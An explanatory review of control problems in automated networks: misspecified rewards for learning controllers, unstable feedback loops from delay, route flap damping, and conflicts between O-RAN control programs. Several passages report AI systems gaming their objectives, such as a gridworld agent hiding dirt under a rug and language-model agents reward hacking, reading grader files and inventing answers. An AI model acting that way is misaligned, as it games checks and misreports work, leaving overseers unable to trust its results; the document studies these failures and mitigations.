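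A cell's traffic load is a poor guide to how much people need it. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) calculated that 64 real cells, about a third of those studied, could have stayed off for an entire week. Residential areas were among the best places to switch cells off, probably because many homes there have fibre. But those residents may need the mobile network most when the fibre fails, which an ordinary week of traffic data will not show.

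The most extreme example is hypothetical. *The LLM as a Network Operator* (2025) shows how a language model might turn "Reduce energy consumption during off-peak hours" into a reward with weights of 0 for throughput, 0 for latency and −1 for energy. Taken literally, these weights give the best score to a network that is completely off.

A scheduler divides a cell's radio capacity among its phones. Engineers have long known that a scheduler with throughput as its only target favors the phones with the strongest signal, because serving them gives the highest total, and that people at the edge of the cell get worse service as a result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) notes that a learning scheduler would behave in much the same way if its reward gave no weight to fairness.

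*Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Optimization and Control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a test at AT&T of a learning controller on a real base station with four phones in a shielded room. The controller chose among five scheduling modes supplied by the vendor. In some experiments the reward was total throughput, and in another it was the slowest phone's speed minus the fastest phone's. After training, the controller beat the best fixed mode on both. The second reward has a loophole, since it reaches its maximum of 0 when all four phones are equally slow. The published curves for that experiment show only the reward, so they don't show whether the phones became more equal by getting slower.

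In simulations for *From Simulation to Practice* (2024), learning schedulers improved throughput most for the users with the worst radio conditions.

Designers have also anticipated the problem in congestion control, which sets how fast computers send data so that links don't overload. *Iroko* (2018) warns that a badly defined reward can cause unexpected behaviour, and includes a penalty for uneven shares so that no machine is starved of bandwidth. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) makes competing data streams settle at equal rates, and *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024) also includes fairness in its reward.

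*CCLab* (2026) comes closest to an observed case, although it involves a testing tool rather than a controller running a network. It trained an adversary, a program that creates difficult network conditions to expose weaknesses in congestion controllers. *CCLab* first rewarded the adversary for anything that lowered the controller's own score, but replaced that reward after preliminary experiments, partly to stop the adversary from lowering a link's use by trivial means.

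There are warnings about misspecified goals in network slicing, but no clear case of one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey that covers slicing, calls reward design a major bottleneck because one controller must balance speed, delay, reliability, fairness, energy and the performance promised to customers.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, 16 of which had never been formally documented. Researchers tend to share such stories as anecdotes, and operators have even less reason to publish them.

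### Do constraints solve the problem?

An obvious reply to the valley example is that the operator forgot a constraint and should add it. Constrained reinforcement learning builds this into training. The controller maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of disconnected people, below a limit *d*:

maximise *J*(reward) subject to *J*(cost) ≤ *d*

A common approach, the Lagrangian method, subtracts λ × cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the controller exceeds the limit. Unlike a penalty with a fixed weight such as *w*, this penalty can grow until the controller gains nothing by exceeding the limit.

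Limits can work well when engineers know what to protect. In *Energy Consumption Optimization in Radio Access Networks (ECO-RAN)*, Mariegaard, Larsen and colleagues (2023) simulated a day in two parts of the Danish city of Aalborg, with 39 and 107 cells. They penalized the controller heavily for each map square where the network failed to meet demand, and barred it from switching off the 800 MHz cells that provide basic coverage. The controller used about 8% less energy than a network with every cell on, and still met demand in every square. But the simulator assumed that demand was spread evenly over the area each cell serves, so the result is weak evidence about service at any particular house.

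A constraint protects only against the failures someone thought to include. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows this on a small simulated floor with four patches of dirt. A sensor rewards the robot when dirt disappears from view, so an ordinary learning agent covered two patches with a rug and took none to the bin. Osei then penalized the agent for covering dirt and for still holding some at the end, and also trained it on demonstrations of proper cleaning. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches to the bin. Osei also reports that it finished the run holding undelivered dirt, which the sensor counted as clean.

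Osei proves that in this simulation the loss exactly equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. The proof relies on a complete list of the ways dirt can disappear from view. Osei could make that list because the simulation has only three, but nobody can make one for a national network.

Standard constraints also tend to limit an average. If a controller may disconnect one person per night on average, it can disconnect all ten people in the valley every tenth night. A hard nightly cap would prevent this. Osei derived a guarantee for one but did not train an agent under that cap.

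Limits are harder to enforce when several controllers share them. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) studies base stations with energy budgets and phones with a limited number of handovers. A handover happens only if a phone requests a new station and that station accepts the request, so neither side controls the handover budget alone.

A controller that learns by trial and error may have to break a limit before it learns to stay within it. Chen and colleagues warn that performance can fall suddenly during training, which could be catastrophic in a network with millions of customers. They suggest training the controller outside the network and freezing it before use, deploying it region by region, and prohibiting some actions.

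The simplest way to constrain a language-model agent is with a written instruction, but the results are mixed. In the test by Prasad and colleagues, a rule against shortcuts cut reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 improved by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got 8.3 points worse. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the exact exploit, which brought its rate in the sales task close to zero. Telling models to skip a task they couldn't do also cut invented answers in the data-entry task to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%.

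Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, worked better in Thaman's test. They cut exploits by 87.7% without making the models less successful at the tasks. Prohibiting an exploit and removing the opportunity for it both depend on knowing the exploit in advance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect their specific instructions to help less in real deployments, where developers would not know every exploit to prohibit.

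## Why does a control loop overshoot and oscillate?

A controller with the right target can still make a network unstable if it acts on old measurements and corrects too strongly. It keeps correcting after the original problem has gone, which creates the opposite problem, and then it overcorrects that one too. Two controllers can get into a similar cycle by undoing each other's changes.

### Delay and the strength of the correction

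Take the two cells from earlier, with A on a busy street and B by a quiet park, and suppose the operator wants them equally loaded. Let *e* be the imbalance, which is A's load minus B's in percentage points. At each step, the controller corrects by a fraction *g* of the imbalance it last measured. That measurement is *d* steps old, because base stations report averages over a period and the reports take time to collect:

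*e*(t+1) = *e*(t) − *g* × *e*(t − *d*)

With no delay, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − *g*. A strong correction of *g* = 1.2 takes an imbalance of 10 to −2, then 0.4, then −0.08, so the loop overshoots but settles quickly.

The same correction fails when the measurements are one step old. The table starts after the imbalance has been 10 for two steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
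| *g* = 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| *g* = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| *g* = 1.2 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

In the bottom row, B is already slightly busier than A at step 1. But the controller still uses the old reading of 10, so it shifts the balance by another 12 points. By step 5 the imbalance is almost twice as large as at the start, and it keeps growing.

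The loop settles only if

0 < *g* < 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2))

Hrabalová and Tomášek's *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method* gives an equivalent formula for delays of one step or more and credits it to Levin and May. The upper limit on *g* is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.28 with five. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves this limit. Exactly at the limit, the swings in the imbalance neither grow nor shrink. With *g* = 1 and a delay of one step, the imbalance repeats the cycle 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 indefinitely.

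A loop can also overshoot and still settle, as it does with *g* = 0.5. With a one-step delay, the loop avoids overshoot only if *g* is at most 0.25, a quarter of the stability limit.

Real networks don't follow such a simple equation. A cell cannot be more than 100% full, for example, so the swings in an unstable loop eventually stop growing and continue between extremes.

### Phones that bounce between cells

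Sometimes a single phone oscillates between cells. *Decentralized Handover Parameter Optimization with MARL for Load Balancing in 5G Networks* (2025) defines a ping-pong handover as one where a phone enters a cell and leaves it within a short time. Every handover requires messages between the phone and the base stations and can briefly interrupt service, so ping-pong handovers waste capacity and make the connection worse.

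The margin in the handover rule prevents most of this. The earlier example's margin of 3 decibels in both directions creates a 6-decibel range in which a phone stays with whichever cell it is already using. Engineers call this hysteresis, meaning that the switching point depends on the system's current state. Networks also set a time-to-trigger, which is how long the condition must hold before a handover starts, so a momentary dip in signal has no effect.

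A load-balancing controller can remove this protection by accident. In the earlier example, it moved both margins together, which kept the range at 6 decibels. Suppose it had instead lowered the A-to-B margin to −5 decibels and left the other at 3. A phone that receives B 4 decibels more weakly than A would then satisfy both rules at once and switch back and forth between the cells, even while stationary.

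Wide margins also cause problems, because a phone leaving a cell holds on to the fading signal for longer and the call may drop before the handover. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025), the simple standard methods depend heavily on how well engineers tune these settings, and engineers have to balance relieving congestion against keeping connections stable.

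Hysteresis does not always stop the load itself from oscillating. In *Guaranteeing and Explaining Stability across Heterogeneous Load Balancing using Calculus Network Dynamics*, Zou, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed that load balancing narrows the differences between base stations at first, but that the loads may then keep swinging. They attribute this to phones putting different loads on different cells. A phone that uses 2% of cell A's capacity might use 3% of cell B's, because B's signal is weaker at the phone's location and needs more radio resources to carry the same data. Moving the phone from A to B then adds more load to B than it removes from A, so each transfer leaves a new imbalance. In their model, the size of the swings depends on this mismatch, on how much load the controller moves at a time and on which cells border each other.

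### How the ARPANET's links took turns

The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, oscillated as a whole in the 1980s. It chose its routes by fixed rules, without any AI. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains what went wrong and how engineers changed the rules.

From 1979, each node measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported any significant change to all the other nodes. Every node then sent its traffic along the path with the lowest total delay. This worked well in light traffic, when a link's delay depends mostly on its length and speed. In heavy traffic, delay comes largely from queues, which depend on where the nodes send their packets, so a delay report was out of date as soon as the nodes acted on it.

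Khanna and Zinky give the example of two regions joined by two identical links. If most of the traffic is on link 1, a queue builds up and the link reports a long delay. All the nodes switch to link 2 at about the same time. Ten seconds later, link 2 reports a long delay and link 1 a short one, so they all switch back. The traffic keeps alternating between the links until it falls, and half of the capacity between the regions is unused at any moment. The swings can also spread congestion, send packets on needless detours and load the network with routing updates.

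Moving all the traffic from one link to the other turns an imbalance of +100 into −100. In the equation, this is a correction of *g* = 2, which reaches the stability limit even with no delay. The correction was this strong because a heavily loaded link could look 20 times worse than an idle one of the same speed, and a slow, busy link could look 127 times worse than a fast, idle one. Also, nothing limited how much a report could change between updates.

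In July 1987 the engineers replaced the measured delay with a revised cost for each link:

- **Smoothing:** the calculation gave equal weight to the latest measurement and the previous average.
- **Deadband:** the cost of a typical link did not rise at all until the link was half full, and nodes did not report changes smaller than about half a hop, where a hop is the cost of crossing one ordinary idle link.
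- **Step limit:** the cost could change by only slightly more than half a hop per update.
- **Ceiling:** a full link could cost about three times as much as an idle one, so it was never worth a detour of more than two extra hops.
- **Gradual start:** a new link began at its highest cost and drew in traffic slowly.

Khanna and Zinky modelled an average link with enough traffic to fill 75% of its capacity. The old rule would drive away more than 90% of that traffic, and the new rule less than 30%.

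In the real network, the average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 milliseconds in May 1987 to 339 in August, although traffic had grown by 13%. The traffic pattern had also changed, with the shortest possible routes 18% shorter, so the new rule does not account for all of the improvement. Still, the number of packets lost to congestion fell sharply as soon as the engineers installed the rule.

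In exchange, the network no longer guaranteed the path with the least delay, even in light traffic. The new rule still allowed oscillation, but only within a limited range. All the nodes still changed their routes together, a cause of the swings that the engineers left in place. Packets carried only their destination, so the nodes needed the same information about the network to forward them consistently, and staggering the changes would have meant redesigning that forwarding system.

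### What the remedies cost

The ARPANET's engineers used most of the standard remedies for oscillation. The two-cell example, again with measurements one step old, shows the drawbacks of such remedies.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker correction: *g* = 0.2 instead of 1.2 | The loop settles without overshooting | A third of the imbalance remains after four steps |
| Deadband: no action on readings below 5 | With *g* = 0.2, the controller stops once the imbalance reaches 3.2 | The last 3.2 points never go away |
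| Step limit: at most 2 points per step | With *g* = 1.2, the imbalance falls to 0 in five steps, then swings between −2 and 2 | An imbalance of 40 takes 20 steps to remove |
| Slower loop: act only every other step | With *g* = 1.2, successive corrections leave −2, 0.4 and −0.08 | A new problem may have to wait an extra step |
| Smoothing: average the last two readings | A single odd reading changes each correction half as much, though it affects two in a row | The limit on *g* falls from 1 to about 0.83 |

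The slower loop works because each reading already includes the effect of the previous correction. This removes the delay that caused the overshoot and oscillation, so even the strong correction is safe.

A deadband stops the controller from reacting to small fluctuations, but it cannot stabilise a loop whose correction is too strong. With *g* = 1.2 and the same deadband of 5, the imbalance still swings from −14 to 19.6 and keeps growing. Smoothing can even destabilise a loop that was just inside the limit, because averaging in an older reading has an effect like extra delay.

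Whether a slower response matters depends on how often the controller runs. If it runs every 15 minutes, a change that the step limit spreads over 20 steps takes five hours, and the crowd that filled the cell has probably gone home by then. If it runs every second, the same change takes 20 seconds.

### Route flap damping

A remedy for instability can also do harm when normal behaviour triggers it. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which use a protocol called BGP to share which addresses they can reach. A route "flaps" when it repeatedly disappears and comes back, for instance because of a faulty link. In the early 1990s, routers across the core of the internet had to process every flap, which sometimes crashed them.

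Engineers responded with route flap damping, which makes a router ignore unstable routes for a while. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, describe how it works. The router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. With Cisco's default settings, the score rises by 1,000 when the neighbour withdraws the route and by 500 when it changes the route's details, such as the path. The score halves every 15 minutes:

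penalty after *t* minutes = starting penalty × 0.5^(*t*/15)

The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and starts using it again when the score falls below 750. The gap between the two thresholds is another case of hysteresis. A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals reaches a score of about 2,740, and the router then does not use it for 28 minutes.

That is reasonable for a link that keeps failing, but BGP also produces a burst of changes when a route fails only once. The routers try longer and longer paths, many of which depend on the same lost connection, and announce each one to their neighbours before withdrawing the route.

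Mao and colleagues work through an example in which one of five routers, all connected to each other, loses its route to a destination. A sixth router, attached to the group from outside, receives three path changes and one withdrawal, which bring the route's score to almost 2,500 (3 × 500 + 1,000, less a little decay). Even if the route soon recovers, the sixth router ignores it for at least 15 minutes, and it has no other way to reach the destination. In simulations of larger groups, a route that had failed once took up to an hour to become usable again, compared with less than 30 seconds without damping.

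Pei, Massey and Zhang later found that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. In 2006 the routing working group of RIPE, a forum of European network operators, advised operators not to use damping. The group reported that a single withdrawal had produced 41 routing events a few networks away, and concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had also become powerful enough to handle most flapping.

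The problem lay largely in the threshold. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), a standards document, draws on a week of measurements from 2010. That week, 3% of the routes caused 36% of the messages, so a router could ignore far fewer routes and still save some work.

| Penalty that triggers damping | Routes ignored | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
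| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggested a test mode that calculates which routes the router would ignore without actually ignoring them. But they advised manufacturers to keep the old defaults to avoid disrupting existing networks. Six years later, Gray, Mosig and colleagues found that at least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, mostly with those outdated defaults (*BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, 2020).

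Each router followed its rule correctly. The rule failed because it relied on the number of times a route changed. At a router several networks away, that number does not distinguish a faulty link from an ordinary search for a new path. Testing one router on its own would not have exposed the problem.

### When the controller learns or is a language model

To use the stability limit, an engineer needs to know roughly how strong the correction is and how long the delay lasts. A learned controller has no single value of *g*, because the size of its response depends on everything it measures and may change when engineers retrain it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) calls this a new source of uncertainty, since the decisions come from learned representations rather than explicit rules. The ARPANET's response also varied with traffic, but its engineers could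 calculate it from the rule.

Learned controllers do not necessarily oscillate more. In the 2025 study that defines ping-pong handovers, controllers were trained to set handover parameters, and only 0.78% of their handovers were ping-pongs, the lowest share among the four methods compared. This low average is encouraging, but it does not limit how large the swings could be under conditions that were not tested.

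Language models add a long and variable delay to the control loop. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes their weaknesses in control engineering terms. The time a model takes to answer acts as a delay. A failed call acts as a lost signal, during which the network keeps its previous setting, and writing numbers as text acts as coarse rounding.

Suppose engineers choose *g* = 0.8, safely below the limit of 1 for an agent that normally works one step behind. If a busy server delays every answer by another step, the limit falls to 0.62 and the same correction becomes unstable. The strength of the correction can also vary, since language models are not always consistent.

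Some experimental evidence suggests that delay matters in such loops. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that estimated the answers to eight numerical questions while an outside program corrected them. Its model of the loop has the same stability limit as the two-cell example. At a correction strength of 0.5, the model predicts that the estimates settle with no lag but not with a five-step lag. The estimates overshot in the actual runs, but the runs did not establish a lasting oscillation. The program also set the correction strength, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a language model would correct a network on its own.

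Part of the delay comes from the software around the model, which collects measurements, calls tools and passes the results back. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that control lag, the number of steps between detecting a problem and getting a correction to the model, is a property of that software and not of the model. An operator could therefore make an agent more stable by feeding results back sooner, without changing the model.

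Many designs avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the fast loop. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), the model writes one configuration for each intent, and a fast controller with fixed rules acts at every step. Engineers can analyse such a controller with ordinary methods. But an agent that keeps revising its configuration in response to results forms a slower loop, which can overshoot if the agent makes a new change before the effects of the last one are visible.

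He and colleagues consider formal guarantees of stability difficult in open radio networks, where controllers work at several speeds, see only part of the network and face random changes in demand. Their design instead limits each action. Before the agent makes a change, a gate checks the predicted risk to service, the model's uncertainty, the number of cells affected and how many changes the agent has made recently. The gate also applies hysteresis so that the agent cannot quickly reverse its changes. These limits restrict how far and how fast the agent can push the network in the wrong direction, much as the half-hop limit did on the ARPANET, but they don't prove that the loop will settle.

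## How do controllers that each work correctly come into conflict?

Two controllers can each have a sensible target, use fresh measurements and make moderate corrections, and still make a network worse when they run together. These controllers are in conflict, meaning that their actions or goals cannot all succeed. Testing each controller separately won't reveal the conflict, because neither one has a fault.

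### Two controllers and one handover offset

The classic pair in mobile networks is load balancing and handover robustness. Both change the cell individual offset, a number of decibels that the network adds to a cell's signal when it compares cells for a handover. With the busy cell A and the quiet cell B from earlier, a phone moves from A to B when

signal from B + offset − signal from A > 3 decibels

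An offset of 4 has the same effect as lowering the margin to −1. It favors B without changing either radio signal, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* uses offsets to shift phones between cells.

Handover robustness is meant to keep calls from dropping as people move around. If phones arrive in B with a signal too weak to hold a call, it lowers the offset so that they stay with A longer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) describes the offset between neighbouring cells as the main setting this function adjusts, and notes that operators already run rule-based versions of the function on 4G networks.

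Suppose the load balancer adds 2 decibels whenever A's load is above 80%, and the handover controller subtracts 2 whenever more than 2% of handovers to B fail. (The figures are only for illustration.)

| Offset | Load on A | Failed handovers | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.5% | The load balancer raises the offset to 2 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.5% | The load balancer raises the offset to 4 |
| 4 | 76% | 3.5% | The handover controller lowers the offset to 2 |

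The offset then alternates between 2 and 4 for as long as the street stays busy, and phones near the border may change cells each time. The remedies for a single overshooting loop don't solve this, because meeting the load target requires an offset of at least 3 and meeting the handover target requires one of at most 2.5. With smaller steps, the offset would hover between those two values, where both controllers miss their targets.

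If the operator accepted 3% of handovers failing, any offset from 3 to 3.5 would suit both controllers. But they change the offset in steps of 2, so they would jump over that range and keep alternating. Two controllers can therefore have compatible goals and still fail to reach a setting that meets both.

Engineers have long known about such clashes. 3GPP has had standards for coordinating self-organising functions since Release 10 of its specifications, according to *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026).

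### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Open RAN makes coordination harder because the control programs can come from different companies, none of which knows what else an operator will install. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the open RAN specifications, distinguishes three types of conflict. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* gives an example of each (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

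- **Direct:** Two programs control the same setting. A handover program and a coverage program might both set a base station's transmit power, each to a different value.
- **Indirect:** The programs control different settings, but one of those settings visibly affects something the other program looks after. The coverage program tilts an antenna, for instance, and more calls drop, although the handover program is trying to prevent dropped calls.
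- **Implicit:** The programs control different settings and the link between them is hidden. A load balancer moves phones into neighbouring cells while an energy-saving program turns down the power of those same cells. The phones arrive to a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

The clash over the handover offset is a direct conflict, the easiest kind to find because an engineer only has to compare the lists of settings that the programs control.

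Wadud and colleagues complain that the official definitions make it hard to tell indirect and implicit conflicts apart. Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) treat the two together in *PACIFISTA*, reasoning that they differ only in how much is known about the connection behind the conflict. An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once an engineer works out that connection. The number of implicit conflicts in a network therefore depends partly on how well its engineers understand it.

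Li and colleagues, whose system assigns control programs to operators' intents, add two types of conflict that originate in the intents. In a policy conflict, two intents rely on the same running program, which could serve either one alone but not both. In an objective incompatibility, the intents' requirements contradict each other. If one intent limits a phone to about 2 Mbps and another guarantees it at least 3 Mbps, no choice of programs can satisfy both.

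### Which conflicts can engineers see in advance?

Janz and colleagues, who work at Huawei, the test equipment maker Viavi and the University of Oulu, published their classification in June 2026 as an internet draft, a working document without formal standing. It covers agents anywhere in a network and sorts their conflicts into five types. (The restart and the power limit in the table are only for illustration.)

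| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One intent keeps a cell's throughput below 5 Mbps and another requires more than 8 |
| Soft contradiction | One intent sets a minimum bandwidth and another a maximum cost |
| Action and ordering conflict | One agent restarts a base station while another is installing new settings on it |
| Impact-level conflict | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature elsewhere cancels the gain |
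| Conflict with something that isn't an intent | An agent raises the power at a site where an engineer has set a limit by hand |

Janz and colleagues think the choice of remedy usually depends more on whether a conflict is visible on inspection or appears only in operation. Anyone who reads the two throughput limits can see that they contradict each other, so software can reject one of them before it reaches the network. By contrast, nobody can generally tell in advance whether a particular minimum bandwidth and maximum cost are achievable together, even though more capacity usually costs more.

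Impact-level conflicts are the hardest to catch because they don't appear in any specification. The antenna tilt and the power-saving feature are each reasonable alone, and the problem arises only from their combined effect on the radio signal. An operator has to test such changes on a simulated network or measure the results afterwards. The draft also calls soft contradictions the most common type in operation, but gives no figures to support this.

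Agents can conflict directly only if they make changes themselves. An agent that just reports or recommends can contribute to a conflict only through whoever acts on its advice. Direct conflict between agents therefore becomes possible when operators let them make changes instead of only recommending them, a step operators are now approaching cautiously.

### A test for whether two agents can share a setting

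Two agents can control the same setting without conflicting. An energy-saving agent and a throughput agent might both control a cell's radio capacity, yet both meet their goals at the same moderate speed. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, point out that existing methods treat every shared setting as a conflict and typically suppress one agent's commands. The paper offers a test for when suppression is necessary.

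In its model, each agent watches a KPI and acts only when the KPI leaves the agent's deadband. An agent with target *r* and tolerance δ accepts any value from *r* − δ to *r* + δ. Take two agents that watch the same KPI, and let agent 1 have the lower target:

agent 1 accepts *r*₁ − δ₁ to *r*₁ + δ₁

agent 2 accepts *r*₂ − δ₂ to *r*₂ + δ₂

Since agent 1 has the lower target, the bottom of its range is always below the top of agent 2's. The ranges therefore overlap whenever the bottom of agent 2's range is no higher than the top of agent 1's:

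*r*₂ − δ₂ ≤ *r*₁ + δ₁

Moving the targets to one side and the tolerances to the other gives the test, which holds whichever target is lower:

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose the energy-saving agent has a target of 23 Mbps, the throughput agent has a target of 33 Mbps, and both have a tolerance of 10 Mbps. Their ranges are 13 to 33 and 23 to 43. These ranges overlap because the targets differ by 10, less than the combined tolerance of 20, so neither agent acts while throughput is between 23 and 33. For targets *r*₁ and *r*₂ with equal tolerance δ, the overlap is 2δ − |*r*₁ − *r*₂| wide.

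For a larger group, it is enough to test every pair. If the range with the highest bottom overlaps the range with the lowest top, every other agent's range also contains that overlap, because all the other bottoms are lower and all the other tops are higher. With 20 agents, this takes 190 comparisons for each KPI, which is trivial for a computer.

The test has a large gap, though, because it compares agents only on KPIs that both of them monitor. The load balancer in the opening example monitors load and the handover controller monitors failed handovers, so they share no KPI and the test would classify them as compatible. To catch that conflict, an engineer would have to work out which offsets each target allows and then compare those ranges. Zolghadr and colleagues leave linked KPIs, along with indirect and implicit conflicts, to future work.

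### Why compatible agents can still miss their targets

Zolghadr and colleagues tried the test in a simulation of one 4G cell with ten stationary phones, each receiving 4.5 Mbps of traffic. A throughput agent and an energy-saving agent both monitored the cell's total throughput and set the number of resource blocks, the units into which a cell divides its radio capacity. Each agent could act every 100 milliseconds.

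Both tolerances were 10 Mbps. The researchers placed the targets at equal distances above and below 28 Mbps and gradually moved them apart, with 100 runs of 15 seconds at each distance. They measured drift, which is how far throughput lies outside an agent's range, as a percentage of the limit it has crossed, averaged over time and over the two agents. Both agents were free to change the setting when they passed the test, but the energy-saving agent had priority when they failed.

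| Difference between targets | Width of the shared range | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 Mbps | 3 Mbps or more | Below 0.2% |
| Between 18 and 20 Mbps | Less than 2 Mbps | About 5.8% |
| More than 20 Mbps | No shared range | Rises to about 26% at a difference of 25 |

The middle row is the surprising one, because the agents' goals are still compatible. It occurs because the simulated cell allowed only 6, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 resource blocks, which left gaps between the throughputs the agents could choose.

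Suppose that 25 blocks produce 27 Mbps and 50 blocks produce 33 Mbps. When the targets are 17 Mbps apart, the shared range is 26.5 to 29.5 Mbps, so 25 blocks satisfy both agents. When the targets are 19 Mbps apart, the shared range shrinks to 27.5 to 28.5 Mbps. The throughput agent then finds 25 blocks too few and raises the number to 50. The energy-saving agent finds 50 too many and lowers it again. They conflict because none of the six settings produces a throughput within the shared range.

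Finer settings would narrow the gap, but low demand can also put a shared range out of reach. In another experiment, the agents' shared range was 37 to 52 Mbps and each phone asked for only 1 Mbps. With 30 phones or fewer, total demand was at most 30 Mbps, so drift was high under every method, however many blocks the cell had. With 50 phones, drift was about 0.2% when the agents shared control and about 4% when one agent always had priority. Two agents may therefore meet their targets at midday and miss them at night, even though their goals haven't changed.

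These results support letting compatible agents share control, at least in a cell this simple. The simulation left out moving phones, neighbouring cells and handovers, which all add the kinds of links the test doesn't check.

### Measuring the damage

*PACIFISTA* was an early attempt to predict how badly two programs would conflict if an operator installed them together. It runs each program alone in a test environment and records how often the program chooses each setting and how the KPIs change. It then compares two programs' records and scores the severity of their conflict from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1. The operator decides how much conflict to tolerate and leaves out programs that would exceed the limit.

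Brach del Prever and colleagues tested this on Colosseum, a large radio emulator at Northeastern University, using a copy of a mobile network in part of Rome. One base station served six devices and divided 50 resource blocks among three slices. Throughput in the broadband slice fell by about 16% when one program was paired with another that made similar choices, and by about 32% when it was paired with one that made very different choices. Elsewhere the paper gives the loss for the second pair as about half, so these figures are rough.

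The allocation also swung more widely as the programs' choices grew further apart. Neither program achieved its goal. In the pair with opposing goals, throughput was lower than with the throughput program alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy-saving program alone.

However, these programs did not respond to the network. Every 250 milliseconds, each drew a new allocation at random around its own fixed average. The experiment therefore shows what happens when two programs keep overwriting each other, which is only part of what happens when two controllers react to each other's changes. *PACIFISTA* also tested three learning programs that shared a goal, and they conflicted less.

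Severity also depended on the traffic. The slice for urgent messages carried so little data that even large disagreements over its blocks hardly affected it. A conflict can also benefit one group of customers while harming another. One program gave the urgent slice 51% more blocks than another program did and cut its queue of waiting data by 84%, while users of the broadband slice lost speed.

### Predicting the outcome from separate tests

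A severity score tells an operator that two programs disagree, but not what service customers would get. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, tried to predict that from tests of each program on its own. Their method assumes that the latest command always wins. A program that sends commands more often then controls the setting for more of the time, and its share is

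share = (1 / its interval) / (sum of 1 / interval over all the programs)

If an energy-saving program acts every 2 seconds and a throughput program every 10, the first takes about 83% of all actions (0.5 / 0.6) and the second about 17% (0.1 / 0.6). The method mixes the two programs' separate records in those proportions to predict how often each number of blocks and each speed will occur.

Timing affects which program has more control, even when both act equally often. If both programs act once a second, but one always sends its command 50 milliseconds after the other, the later program controls the setting 95% of the time. An operator who gave the two programs equal authority would in practice have given nearly all of it to the later one. The researchers suggest correcting the shares for how long each command stays in force.

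A test of the method on Colosseum used one base station, three moving devices and two programs that raised or lowered the allocation by three blocks at a time. The programs ran together at three combinations of intervals: 1 second each, 2 and 10 seconds, and 10 and 2 seconds. The predicted share of throughput readings at or below any given speed was within 17 percentage points of the measured share. For the number of blocks, the largest error was 45 points.

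The largest error came when the energy-saving program acted more often. The prediction included many very low allocations, but the program always left enough capacity to meet requests and changed the allocation only in small steps. Because the other program regularly added blocks, the allocation rarely fell to the levels reached when the energy-saving program ran alone. Its behaviour depended on what the other program did, which separate tests cannot capture. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy may fall when programs react strongly to each other.

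The throughput predictions look better partly because throughput was easier to predict. The two programs produced fairly similar throughput even when each ran alone, so any mixture of the two records would have given a close prediction. The method looks useful for choosing how often each program should act, but the test covered only one pair of programs at three combinations of intervals.

### Detecting conflicts while programs run

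Other researchers look for conflicts in a running network. For *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026), Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues built a 5G cell in a lab with five ordinary smartphones. One program divided the cell's capacity among three slices, starting with about a third each, and moved capacity from quiet slices to busy ones. Another guaranteed one phone in each slice at least 40% of the cell's capacity.

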